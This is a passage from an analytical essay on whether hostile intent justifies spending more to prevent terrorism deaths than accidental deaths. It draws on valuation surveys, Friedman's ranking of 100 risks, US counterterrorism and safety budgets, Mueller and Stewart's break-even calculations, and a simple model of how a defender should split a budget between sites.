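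The answers were also consistent with people's behaviour and experience. Those who wore seat belts more often gave more weight to traffic deaths, and those who had experienced a hurricane gave more weight to disaster deaths. In the model that included these differences, a disaster death had a weight of 0.0059 among people who had never experienced a hurricane and 0.0081 among those who had. A terrorism death had a weight of 0.0094, or 0.0119 among people who wanted the government to help future victims of terrorism. One terrorism death was therefore worth about 1.2 to 2.0 disaster deaths, depending on the respondent's experience of hurricanes and views on government help.

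### Terrorism deaths and traffic deaths

In the survey, Americans valued preventing terrorism deaths almost twice as highly as preventing deaths from natural disasters, but only about as highly as preventing traffic deaths, the only accidental deaths included. If intent were enough to make a death more important to prevent, people should have valued preventing terrorism deaths more than either of the others.

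Viscusi and Zeckhauser had earlier pointed out that people choose to drive and gain mobility from it, whereas nobody chooses to face terrorism or gets anything in return. On that reasoning, people should have valued preventing a terrorism death more than preventing a traffic death even without any reaction to intent, which makes it more striking that they valued the two equally.

Self-interest may have raised the value people placed on preventing traffic deaths. Most Americans are far more likely to die in a crash than in an attack, so a traffic policy is more likely to protect the person choosing it. Viscusi adjusted for differences between respondents, but this may not have removed an advantage that traffic safety had for nearly everyone. If intent raised the value of preventing terrorism deaths by 50 percent, and self-interest did the same for traffic deaths, people would value the two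 equally, just as they would if neither effect existed. Some people may also have had drunk drivers in mind, which would make traffic deaths seem less accidental.

The low value people place on preventing disaster deaths has explanations that do not involve attackers. Viscusi thought that people were less generous towards disaster victims who seemed to have taken extra risks because they expected help afterwards, and towards victims they did not identify with. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) noted that people who build beachfront homes in hurricane zones face much more danger than people inland, while people have less control over their exposure to terrorism. Part of the twofold gap may therefore reflect how people judge homeowners who live in dangerous places.

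### Murder and industrial accidents

A British study, *Dread risks* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2006), is a closer match to the bomb and the valve because it included both murder and accidents at hazardous production plants. It was designed to separate how much people dread a cause of death from how likely they think it is to kill them. In the study, "dread" means everything about a cause except its probability, including pain, lack of control and blame.

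Participants first saw risks without names. They might learn, for instance, that "Accident A" and "Accident C" each killed a certain number of people in 50 million every year. They then said how large an increase in one risk would be as bad as a fixed increase in the other. Later they answered similar questions with the causes named. The researchers measured dread by dividing the second answer by the first:

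dread factor = ratio with names ÷ ratio without names

For example, a participant might consider an extra risk of 10 in 50 million from an unnamed cause as bad as an extra risk of 20 in 50 million from the reference cause, a ratio of 2. If the ratio rises to 3 when the participant learns that the first cause is murder and the reference cause is pedestrian accidents, the dread factor for murder is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

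Robinson and colleagues report results from 145 people. Relative to pedestrian accidents, murder and plant accidents both had dread factors between 0.8 and 1.9, while fires in public places had a factor of 5.8 and rail accidents 8.7. Participants saw the same average yearly risk for murder and plant accidents, 250 in 50 million.

The highest factors are hard to take literally, because some participants followed simple rules that led to irrational answers. Even so, people dreaded two kinds of accident more than murder. Chilton and colleagues also found that a low personal risk can cancel much of the effect of dread on what people will pay. This may apply to terrorism, which frightens many people but is very unlikely to kill any one of them.

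### Does terrorism double the standard value?

American officials need a value per statistical life when they compare the costs and benefits of a security rule. In research partly funded by US Customs and Border Protection, Robinson and colleagues recommended $6.5 million in 2008 dollars, with a likely range of $5.1 million to $8.2 million. They took this from a study of wages and job risks. They argued that terrorism is more dreaded, less voluntary and less controllable than danger at work, and that its odds are harder to know. They suggested that these qualities might raise the value, "possibly doubling" it to about $13 million.

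Very little of the evidence for doubling concerns terrorism. Robinson and colleagues reviewed 15 surveys, and only Viscusi's covered attacks. The others covered dangers such as cancer, air travel and nuclear waste. Swedes valued air safety twice as highly as taxi safety, while people in North Carolina saw no difference between dying in a car crash and dying of lymphoma. Robinson and colleagues set aside the two studies with the most extreme ratios, including the British study of dread, and judged the highest remaining ratios to be around two. One study of cancer found values up to three times as high as for car accidents.

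Robinson and colleagues therefore cautiously propose "a factor of two at most", a limit inferred mostly from other dangers. Viscusi's survey suggests a factor closer to one. He found that people valued preventing terrorism deaths and traffic deaths about equally, and the standard value is based on fatal accidents at work, about 43 percent of which involve transport. Robinson and colleagues accept that there may be no difference, but wonder whether people would have answered differently if Viscusi had described a wider range of attacks than September 11.

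The argument about vague odds rests on three of the 15 surveys, in which vague odds raised values by a factor of two or less. The chance of a terrorist attack is hard to estimate because terrorists choose when and where to strike, but the chance that a new technology will fail can also be hard for engineers to estimate. A premium for vague odds would apply in both cases, so it wouldn't be an effect of intent.

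The value placed on preventing a death can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile. A rule that costs $1.3 billion a year must prevent 200 deaths a year to cover its cost if each prevented death is valued at $6.5 million, but only 100 if the value is $13 million.

Smith, Mansfield and Clayton (2009), in *Valuing a Homeland Security Policy*, found that households would pay between $100 and $200 to prevent a shoulder-fired missile attack on an airliner. If each of roughly 115 million American households paid $100, the total would be $11.5 billion. At $6.5 million per death, that would pay to prevent about 1,770 deaths, or the loss of seven airliners carrying 250 people each.

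Households may have been willing to pay for more than saving passengers' lives, because a missile attack could also ground flights across the country, frighten travellers for months and damage the economy. Some people may also have named a sum that felt right for a serious threat without considering how likely it was. To isolate the effect of intent, researchers would have to ask the same households what they would pay to prevent a mechanical failure that was equally likely, killed as many people and disrupted air travel just as much.

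### Officials and experts

Officials might value safety differently from the people they serve. To test this, Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, asked public administrators and members of the public to choose between safety projects as if they were policy-makers. They compared the two groups' views on large and small accidents, actual and perceived risk, and the trade-off between deaths and serious injuries for different ages and kinds of accident. Because both groups played the same role, any differences were more likely to come from their priorities than from the demands of an official's job.

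However, every project concerned accidents, so the study doesn't show whether officials would pay more to stop an attacker. Researchers could easily repeat it with some projects to prevent sabotage.

Some evidence suggests that experts want less action because they see less danger. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* compared 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis with 150 non-experts. Differences in how much action people wanted depended largely on how much they worried, and worry depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was. The experts gave lower probabilities. If the same is true of security officials, correcting the public's estimates should bring the public and officials closer to agreement on how much action to take.

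### Friedman's 100 risks

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that better estimates of risk would change Americans' priorities much. In *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), he argues that Americans know roughly which risks kill the most people, but base their priorities more on which victims they think deserve protection and what they think government is for. A voter may know that motorcycle accidents kill far more people than terrorists do, and still want the government to spend more on preventing terrorism because motorcyclists accept the risk.

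In the summer of 2017, Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 dangers. The list included 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, and possible catastrophes such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes. Each person saw 60 randomly chosen pairs and answered questions such as which danger had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, which the government had more responsibility to reduce, and which it should spend more to reduce. A danger's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

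People's ranking of the dangers by deaths matched the official figures well, with a correlation of 0.82. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths but third as a priority for spending, after cancer and heart disease.

| Danger | Priority for spending | Deaths, as people saw them | Unfair to victims | Government's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 |
| Contaminated drinking water | 5 | 61 | 4 | 3 |
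| Homicide | 15 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Chemical spills | 25 | 77 | 20 | 8 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Earthquakes | 83 | 80 | 47 | 81 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 96 | 93 | 69 |

Some dangers without an attacker ranked very high. People gave contaminated water a higher priority than homicide, though they thought homicide killed far more people. Artificial intelligence ranked near the bottom, but the survey was done in 2017 and had no separate questions about misuse and loss of control.

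Friedman then tested which judgments best predicted priorities. How much harm people thought a danger did accounted for about a third of the variation in priority scores. Adding unfairness and government responsibility raised this to 83 percent. With rounded figures, the equation was

priority = −0.07 + 0.29 × harm + 0.48 × unfairness + 0.37 × responsibility

Terrorism scored 0.48 for harm, 0.84 for unfairness and 0.85 for responsibility, which gives a predicted priority of 0.79, close to the actual score of 0.80. The prediction based on harm alone would have been 0.49. The pattern was similar among Republicans and Democrats, and among people with and without college degrees.

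The equation is less accurate for car accidents, predicting a score of 0.66 when the actual score was 0.54. It therefore predicts that terrorism will score only about 0.13 higher than car accidents, half the actual difference of 0.26. Something else must explain the other half. For example, people may think that drivers should look after themselves, or that the government has already done most of what it can about road safety.

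Viscusi's respondents valued terrorism and traffic deaths equally, while Friedman's ranked terrorism 45 places higher. Both results can be true because the studies asked different questions. Viscusi told people how many deaths each policy would prevent, but Friedman asked which danger should receive more money without specifying what the money would achieve. Someone could value the two kinds of death equally and still want to spend much more against terrorism, either because they expect the spending to be more effective or because they see national security as the government's job.

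### Values or mistakes?

Friedman's explanation competes with the view that people prioritise terrorism because they misjudge it. Friedman argues that mistakes about deaths would have to be implausibly large, since people would need to overestimate terrorism's death toll by a factor of ten thousand to think it deadlier than traffic. That figure depends on a narrow definition of terrorism. Friedman cites 135 Americans killed by terrorists of all kinds from 2004 to 2013, or 13.5 a year. Car accidents killed 19,928 people in 2015, about 1,500 times as many. The ratio reaches ten thousand only if one counts just the 20 deaths from jihadist attacks on American soil. Still, it is hard to believe that people who usually ranked dangers correctly would be wrong by a factor of 1,500.

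Misjudgments about the future are more plausible. People ranked terrorism first among all 100 dangers for how likely it was to get worse, and they tended to give higher priority to dangers they expected to grow. A person can know that terrorists killed few Americans last year and still greatly overestimate how many they will kill in the next ten years. Friedman's comparisons also show only how people rank dangers, so everyone could overestimate deaths from terrorism and still rank it roughly correctly. People ranked it somewhat too high, at 51st for deaths when it was actually 73rd.

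Emotion could also shape what people consider unfair. Worry correlated slightly more strongly with spending priority (0.84) than unfairness did (0.82), and worry and unfairness were closely related. Unfairness was the better predictor when Friedman analysed all the judgments together, but the two are difficult to separate with only 100 dangers and such similar scores. Friedman acknowledges that people may also call a danger unfair to justify spending they already support for another reason.

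Deliberate harm is only one reason people judge a danger to be unfair. In a follow-up survey, Friedman asked 500 people to explain their choices. When choosing the more unfair of two dangers, they cited the victims' lack of control as the main reason 21 percent of the time and deliberate harm 10 percent of the time. Most of the dangers on the list involve no attacker, so deliberate harm probably matters much more to judgments about terrorism than it did in these answers overall.

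An experiment could help to show whether people favour preventing attacks because they overestimate the risk or because they consider murder a greater wrong. Researchers could describe an attack and an accident with the same death toll, probability and victims, and ask participants how they would divide a budget between preventing them. They could then give a random half of the participants accurate figures for past deaths and expert forecasts for the next ten years. Participants who saw the figures should shift money towards preventing the accident if they had overestimated the risk of attack, but should change their answers little if they simply consider murder worse.

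The same experiment could test whether passing emotions affect people's choices by making some participants angry about an unrelated event before they divide the budget. Researchers could also tell participants what their choices imply, for example that they would let ten people die in accidents to save one from an attack, and invite them to reconsider. Someone acting on a considered value should be more willing to keep that ratio than someone who had never noticed it.

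A preference that persists through all these tests could still rest on a factual mistake. A person who mistakenly believes that extra policing stops most attacks will keep supporting it after learning how few people terrorists kill. To detect that mistake, researchers would also have to ask how many deaths people expect each policy to prevent.

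## What governments spend against terrorism and against accidents

Friedman's respondents ranked terrorism third among 100 dangers for government spending, and it is also a high priority in American budgets. In 2017 the federal government spent about $71 billion protecting the country from terrorist attacks, which had killed about eleven people a year since 2002. It spent roughly $4 billion on road safety in a year when about 37,000 people died on the roads. The two dangers differ in intent, but budgets also depend on what officials expect to happen next, what else the money buys and whom voters will blame.

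### What the totals include

There is no official total of US homeland security spending for recent years. The White House budget office used to publish a report adding up what each agency spent to detect, deter, protect against and respond to terrorist attacks inside the United States, but Congress replaced it with a report on cybersecurity. The last full year covered by the old report is 2017.

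A study group at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, estimated in *Counterterrorism Spending* (2018) that the US federal government spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism from 2002 to 2017. About 60 percent was emergency and war funding for the Pentagon, 35 percent was homeland security, and most of the rest was war-related diplomacy and aid. Spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and had fallen to $175 billion by 2017.

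The estimate could be too high or too low. It leaves out most secret intelligence work and all state and city spending. But it includes some routine military costs, because a 2011 law capped ordinary budgets but not war budgets, which gave officials a reason to move ordinary expenses into war budgets. A member of the study group wrote in Just Security's *The Unknown Cost of America’s Counterterrorism Efforts* that the work raised questions about what counts as counterterrorism. The Iraq war is the hardest case to classify, because the American government justified the invasion mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

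Brown University's Costs of War project calculated a much higher total in 2021, $8 trillion. Its total also included interest on war borrowing, increases in the Pentagon's ordinary budget and $2.2 trillion for veterans' future care.

Homeland security spending is the better figure to compare with spending on accident prevention, because it excludes the wars. It rose from $15.9 billion in 2001 to a peak of $74 billion in 2009. About half went through the Department of Homeland Security, which spent two-thirds of its share on aviation and border security. The department's total budget cannot replace the missing official series, because it also covers immigration enforcement, the Coast Guard and disaster relief.

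The table lists these budgets alongside deaths. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 172 people murdered by terrorists of all kinds on American soil from 2002 to 2017. The disaster budgets come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), and the disaster deaths come from *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (Mueller and Stewart, 2018). The road spending figure combines the budgets of the federal vehicle and truck safety agencies with federal grants for safer highways.

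| Budget | Spending a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Counterterrorism including wars, 2002–2017 | $177 billion | 11 |
| Homeland security alone, 2017 | $71 billion | 11 (average for 2002–2017) |
| Federal road safety, 2017 | about $4 billion | about 37,000 |
| Federal workplace safety agency, 2017 | about $0.55 billion | about 5,100 |
| Natural disaster relief, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | 630 (1999–2008) |
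| Natural disaster preparedness, 1985–2004 | $0.195 billion | 630 (1999–2008) |

The last column counts the people who died despite the spending, not those it saved, so it does not measure what the money achieved. The choice of years also matters, because including 2001 raises the average for terrorism from 11 deaths a year to about 185.

Federal budgets also leave out most of the cost of road safety, because federal rules require carmakers to fit equipment such as air bags, and buyers pay for it in the price of the car. Some of the figures are also old. Road deaths were about 39,000 in 2024, and the main federal grant programme for disaster preparedness offered about $2.3 billion for 2022, far more than in the years Healy and Malhotra studied. The Trump administration announced in April 2025 that it would end that programme, and a group of states sued to keep it.

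Spending to prevent attacks and accidents is easier to compare at chemical plants. The Department of Homeland Security spent roughly $75 million a year on a programme that checked plants' defences against terrorists. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion in West, Texas, had a budget of about $11 million a year. But other federal agencies enforce rules to prevent chemical accidents, and plant owners pay for most precautions against both attacks and accidents. The prospect of an attack also does not always sustain funding, since Congress let the anti-terrorism programme lapse in July 2023.

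### The break-even method

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart developed a simple way to judge such budgets. A security measure pays for itself if the losses it averts are worth at least what it costs. Suppose *N* attacks a year would take place without the measure, each attack would cause a loss *L*, and the measure averts a share *r* of that loss, either by stopping attacks or by limiting their damage. The measure then saves N × L × r a year. Setting this equal to the yearly cost *C* gives

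N = C / (L × r)

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and averts half the loss from attacks that would each cost $5 billion. It breaks even if there would otherwise be N = 1 / (5 × 0.5) = 0.4 attacks a year, or two every five years. An official can calculate this without knowing how likely an attack is, and then judge whether that rate is believable.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied the method to the increase in domestic counterterrorism spending since 2001. They estimated that annual spending had risen by $75 billion from an earlier $25 billion, with $50 billion of the increase going to federal homeland security, $15 billion to intelligence and $10 billion to states and cities. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public already prevented 45 percent of losses, and that the extra spending prevented another 50 percent.

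| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

To justify the increase in spending, the country would have had to face almost one Boston bombing a day, or three attacks on the scale of September 11 every four years. Mueller and Stewart consider attacks this frequent implausible and conclude that the increase was too large.

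Most of their assumptions favour the spending. They used high estimates of losses and left out nearly $50 billion a year in other costs, such as time lost in airport queues. A value of 50 percent for *r* is also generous, since organisations tend to adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. They cite a study of shopping centres in which asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances cut it by 15 percent and cost much more.

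Some security spending can be justified by this method. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year. If it averts 90 percent of losses, it pays for itself if an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some people would find that rate plausible. They also think hardened cockpit doors were worth the money, but that air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme, were not.

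Counting only lives saved leads to a similar conclusion about total spending. The Cato Institute divided spending by $15 million per life, roughly the doubled value that Robinson and colleagues had suggested for terrorism deaths. To justify its cost, all counterterrorism from 2002 to 2017 would have had to save 11,796 lives a year, and homeland security alone 4,077. A later Cato Institute figure (2022) for domestic spending is about 4,800 a year. These calculations ignore damage to property and the economy, so they overstate how many lives the spending would have to save. They are also not independent of the other estimates, because Mueller is a fellow at Cato and sat on the Stimson study group.

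Placing a higher value on lives lost to terrorism than on lives lost to accidents does little to justify counterterrorism spending. In their 2018 article, Mueller and Stewart put all domestic counterterrorism spending at $115 billion a year, which would have to stop 23 London-size attacks annually to justify its cost. The 52 deaths in London account for only about $0.4 billion of the assumed $5 billion loss per attack. Doubling the value of those lives raises the loss to $5.4 billion and lowers the required number of attacks from 23 to about 21. Even multiplying the value by ten would lower the number only to about 13.

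Intent could have a larger effect on the other $4.6 billion, which is mostly lost ticket revenue, tourism and retail trade. Some customers might have carried on as usual after an equally deadly gas explosion. Nobody has measured how many, so the estimates can't show how much of the indirect loss comes from knowing that someone planned the attack.

### Did the spending keep deaths low?

Defenders of the budgets argue that the defences are the reason few people have died. In 2009 Dick Cheney, the former vice president, credited security measures with saving perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives. This argument is compatible with the break-even method, because nobody can observe *N*, the number of attacks that would have happened without the spending.

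Mueller and Stewart used failed plots to try to estimate how many people terrorists would kill in the United States without counterterrorism. From September 11 to the end of 2017, they counted 124 Islamist extremist plots against the country. The plotters carried out 27 in some form and killed people in ten, for an average of about six deaths a year. The authorities broke up the other 97. Most of those plotters were amateurs with few weapons and little idea how to get more, and Mueller and Stewart think the yearly toll might have been 12 or perhaps 18 if nobody had stopped them.

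Officials often say they have also stopped plots they cannot reveal. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who had access to the secret reports, said he had seen no significant plot that the government disrupted and kept quiet. Mueller and Stewart also question whether the new defences made attackers give up, arguing that a determined killer can always find an unguarded crowd. There were also few plots in the first months after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place.

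The failed plots are weaker evidence than they look, because early arrests catch people before they have learned to build a bomb. Successful policing would therefore make plotters seem incompetent. Airport security may also have blocked the most destructive method without stopping other kinds of attack. But Mueller and Stewart's estimate would have to be far too low to change their conclusion. Thirty London-size attacks would kill about 1,560 people a year, almost 90 times their upper figure of 18.

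### Rare catastrophes

A more serious objection is that counting ordinary attacks overlooks rare, catastrophic ones. If one attack in a century could kill a hundred thousand people, it might outweigh all the others, and we could learn little about that risk from fifteen quiet years.

By this formula, someone who defends the extra $75 billion a year on these grounds must believe that the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on a port would be at least 15 percent without the defences. This assumes that an attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion and that the spending would avert half of it. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year, which is above that threshold. No such explosion happened in the next eleven years, though at Garwin's rate the chance of that was only about 9 percent.

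Eleven years without a nuclear attack are strong evidence against an annual risk of 20 percent but very weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent, since at 1 percent there would be no attack in eleven years nine times out of ten. If the risk is 1 percent, halving it would save an expected $5 billion a year for an attack on a port, or $25 billion for one on Grand Central Station, where the assumed loss is $5 trillion. Both amounts are less than the spending costs. The spending also probably would not halve the risk, since so much of it pays for airport and border checks.

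Mueller and Stewart add that tornado deaths also vary as much as twentyfold from year to year, and people still analyse tornadoes sensibly. The comparison is not very reassuring, because deaths from terrorism could vary far more than that. A nuclear attack would be thousands of times deadlier than the shooting at Fort Hood.

Viscusi, whose survey found that people valued preventing terrorism deaths and traffic deaths about equally, thought it was very hard to say how much the country should spend against terrorism. This was because estimates of the chance of an attack were "all over the map", unlike those for car accidents, he said in a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond interview, *W. Kip Viscusi* (2007). The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism* that a hundred years of experience had already shown the problem to be small.

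Viscusi then sent Caplan his own estimates, which appear in *Viscusi Speaks*. His median for deaths from domestic terrorism in the coming year was zero, and his mean was 50. A 98 percent chance of no deaths and a 2 percent chance of 2,500 would give those figures, with the expected deaths coming from a rare disaster. Caplan concluded that the country was paying more than a billion dollars for each life saved. But Viscusi was estimating deaths with the defences in place, and Caplan's figure holds only if the defences prevented no more deaths than the 50 Viscusi expected.

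### What else the money buys

Security budgets also pay for things that have little to do with terrorism. Border officers catch smugglers, and a hospital that has practised for a bombing copes better with a train crash. If half of the $75 billion bought benefits of this kind, the number of Boston-size attacks needed to justify the spending would fall from 300 to 150 a year. That is still far more than anyone expects, but a similar adjustment could determine whether a cheaper programme is justified.

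Reassurance is another possible benefit. Michael Hayden, who led the National Security Agency in 2001, recalled telling his staff that they would keep America free by making Americans feel safe. Mueller and Stewart argue that if that was the aim, the spending failed, because many Americans kept telling pollsters that the country was less safe from terrorism than before September 11. But the polls can't show how people would have felt without the spending. Visible security could even remind them of the danger.

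Agencies have rarely done these calculations. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council praised the Department of Homeland Security's methods for natural hazards as "near state of the art", but found no adequate methods behind its counterterrorism decisions. The size of the budget is therefore poor evidence that officials considered the risks and decided that an intentional death matters more than an accidental one.

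### Anthrax letters and natural pandemics

Biodefence allows a closer comparison, since the same vaccines, laboratories and hospitals may be needed whether or not someone released a germ on purpose. In 2004, after the anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attack. The Department of Health and Human Services spent $71 billion on homeland security from 2002 to 2017, mainly on defence against catastrophic threats and emergency preparedness.

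The US government also set aside large sums for natural disease. When bird flu spread in 2005, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and Congress provided about $6 billion within a year. Once people were frightened, the lack of an attacker did little to stop lawmakers from paying for protection.

BioShield had funds reserved for a decade, while the influenza money came as short-term emergency grants. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that anthrax vaccine purchases had taken up nearly half the national medical stockpile's yearly budget for most of the previous decade. Before Covid-19, which killed more than a million Americans, officials had not replaced most of the protective masks that the stockpile handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

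Hostile intent probably helped start the anthrax vaccine purchases, but they continued partly for other reasons. The government is almost the only buyer, so the manufacturer would stop making the vaccine without a steady contract, and it lobbied hard to keep one. Masks have many commercial buyers, which made it easier to assume that hospitals could get more when they needed them. Much of the research money helped against both deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks, so no one can divide it neatly between the two.

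### Terrorism and climate change

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, Cass Sunstein (2007) took up the comparison from Gilbert's newspaper essay. He noted that the United States had already spent more on the Iraq war than it would have expected to pay for joining the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases.

Sunstein thinks Americans roughly compare costs and benefits. They expected action against terrorism to protect them soon at a bearable price, and action on climate change to cost them a lot and mostly help other people later. He thinks four things distort this comparison: probability neglect, the ease of recalling vivid examples, outrage at wrongdoers, and too little concern for the future.

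Of these four, only outrage depends on someone having done wrong. The other three would favour action against any sudden and memorable disaster, including an accidental one. A country also keeps most of the benefit of guarding its own airports, but shares the benefit of cutting its emissions with the whole world. Even a government without psychological bias would therefore have some reason to treat the two policies differently.

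Sunstein predicted in 2007 that Americans would support major climate policies only if the costs seemed acceptably low or new information, such as a striking disaster, convinced them that they would benefit fairly soon. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 fits the first condition. It promised about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as subsidies, without a general tax on carbon. Congress repealed many of the subsidies in 2025. Climate change had no more of a human enemy in 2022 than in 2007, so how a policy spreads its costs can matter a good deal even when nobody intends harm.

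### Blame and votes

Officials lose little by spending too much on security, because each taxpayer pays a small share and nobody can prove the money was wasted. But if they reject a measure shortly before an attack, they can expect to see the rejected memo in the newspapers. Michael Sheehan, a former deputy director for counterterrorism in New York City, said that "it's always safer to predict the worst", since people rarely hold anyone to account for predicting a disaster that did not happen.

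In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) think officials exaggerate this danger. George W. Bush's approval ratings soared after September 11. Ronald Reagan eventually withdrew troops from Lebanon in response to the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American servicemen there, and he easily won re-election in 1984. In 2007, as mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg compared the risk of terrorism to that of lightning and told people to "get a life", and he too was re-elected. Mueller and Stewart conclude from such cases that voters have often accepted a restrained response.

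Spain is a counterexample to the claim that voters seldom punish governments for terrorist attacks. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people, and the governing party lost a general election three days later. Many voters were angry that ministers had kept blaming Basque separatists despite evidence that Islamists were responsible, so they may have punished the government for what it said about the attack as well as for failing to prevent it. Officials can act on a fear of blame even if voters seldom punish anyone, since seeing one colleague lose a career may be enough to make them careful.

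Healy and Malhotra compared disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote.

This was expensive because preparedness spending reduced later damage. A 1 percent rise in that spending over two presidential terms cut damage in the next term by about 0.1 percent. Since the country lost far more to disasters than it spent preparing for them, each extra dollar averted about $7.37 of damage in one term. Healy and Malhotra added up the benefits over later terms, reducing them for interest and wear, and estimated a total of about $15 per dollar spent. That is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and they warn that the next project would probably achieve less.

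Voters may be more far-sighted than this suggests. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings can be true, since a voter can want better flood defences and still not know, on election day, whether the president paid for any.

Healy and Malhotra's result makes counterterrorism spending harder to explain. Most homeland security money also goes to prevention, and its benefits are just as hard to see as those of a flood wall. If voters ignored prevention in general, politicians should have neglected both counterterrorism and disaster preparedness. Spending on natural-disaster preparedness, excluding grants to firefighters, did fall, from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, but Healy and Malhotra think this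 was probably because priorities shifted towards terrorism. With the firefighter grants, most of which related to terrorism, spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

Intent may be part of the answer, if voters expect the government to prevent bombings but to clean up after hurricanes. But the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters also punish presidents for droughts and floods, so blame doesn't require an attacker. Visibility may matter too, since millions of travellers pass through airport security every week and very few people ever notice a stronger levee.

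### How much of the gap intent explains

Using 2017 figures, homeland security spending was about $6.5 billion for each terrorism death, and federal road safety spending was about $108,000 for each road death, a ratio of about 60,000 to 1. Averaging terrorism deaths over a period that includes 2001 cuts the ratio to about 3,600. If half the security budget serves other purposes, and if carmakers, drivers and states together spend nine times as much on road safety as the federal government does, the ratio falls to about 180. The last two adjustments are guesses, but they show how much of the original gap could come from which spending is counted.

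Surveys suggest that people value preventing a death from terrorism at most twice as much as preventing other deaths, and possibly no more. Doubling the value would reduce the gap from 180 to 90, so valuing intended deaths more highly explains little of it. The rest must come from other causes, such as expected catastrophes, the indirect costs of fear, poor analysis and the politics of blame. Intent probably contributes to several of these, but we can't tell how much from budget figures.

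Viscusi and Zeckhauser stressed the benefits of driving, which help explain why Americans put up with road deaths. But terrorism's lack of benefits doesn't explain why Americans spend so much against it. Lightning has no benefits either and kills about 31 Americans a year, yet it has prompted little public action beyond lightning rods.

Comparing terrorism with murder helps test the role of intent, since murderers also mean to kill. American states and cities spent about $115 billion on police in 2017, and there are roughly 16,000 homicides in a typical year. Even if all that money went to preventing murder, it would come to about $7 million per death, compared with about $380 million for terrorism when the average includes 2001. Governments therefore spend at least fifty times as much per death on terrorism as on murder, although both are intentional.

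## When hostile intent justifies a stronger response

Intent alone can't explain why governments spend so much on fighting terrorism, but the extra spending could still be justified. A hostile group can change its plans, strike again or inspire others, and its victims may suffer more than the victims of an accident. Any of these could be a reason for a stronger response, but they don't apply to every attack, and they also apply to some accidents.

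### An attacker goes where the defences are weak

One argument for a stronger response is that attackers, unlike storms, can study the defences before choosing a target. A defender who plans only for chance events will therefore leave openings for an attacker, so attacks seem to call for more protection.

As an invented case, suppose a defender has two sites. A hit on site A costs 100 if the site is undefended, and a hit on site B costs 60. Spending the whole budget on one site halves the loss there, and spending part of the budget reduces the loss in proportion. If *x* is the share that goes to A, then

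loss at A = 100 − 50x

loss at B = 60 − 30(1 − x) = 30 + 30x

If a storm is equally likely to hit either site, the average loss is 65 − 10x. This is lowest when *x* is 1, so the whole budget should go to A. But an attacker who sees that plan will strike B for 60, since a strike on A would now do only 50 of damage. The defender does best by making the two sites equally unattractive:

100 − 50x = 30 + 30x, so x = 70/80 = 0.875

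With 87.5 percent of the budget at A and 12.5 percent at B, the loss is 56.25 wherever the attacker strikes.

| Plan | Average loss from a storm | Loss from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | 100 (at A) |
| Everything to A | 55 | 60 (at B) |
| In proportion to value (62.5% to A) | 58.75 | 68.75 (at A) |
| 87.5% to A, 12.5% to B | 56.25 | 56.25 (at either) |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, derived general rules for such problems. A defender should concentrate money on the sites where it reduces losses most when the threat is chance, but spread it to protect whichever site is most vulnerable when the threat is a strategic opponent. They note that neither rule matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. In this example, proportional division does worse than the other two spending plans against both chance and a strategic opponent.

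The example assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. The political scientist Robert Powell relaxed that assumption in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) and showed that the defender should limit the best result the attacker can get even when the two sides value the sites differently.

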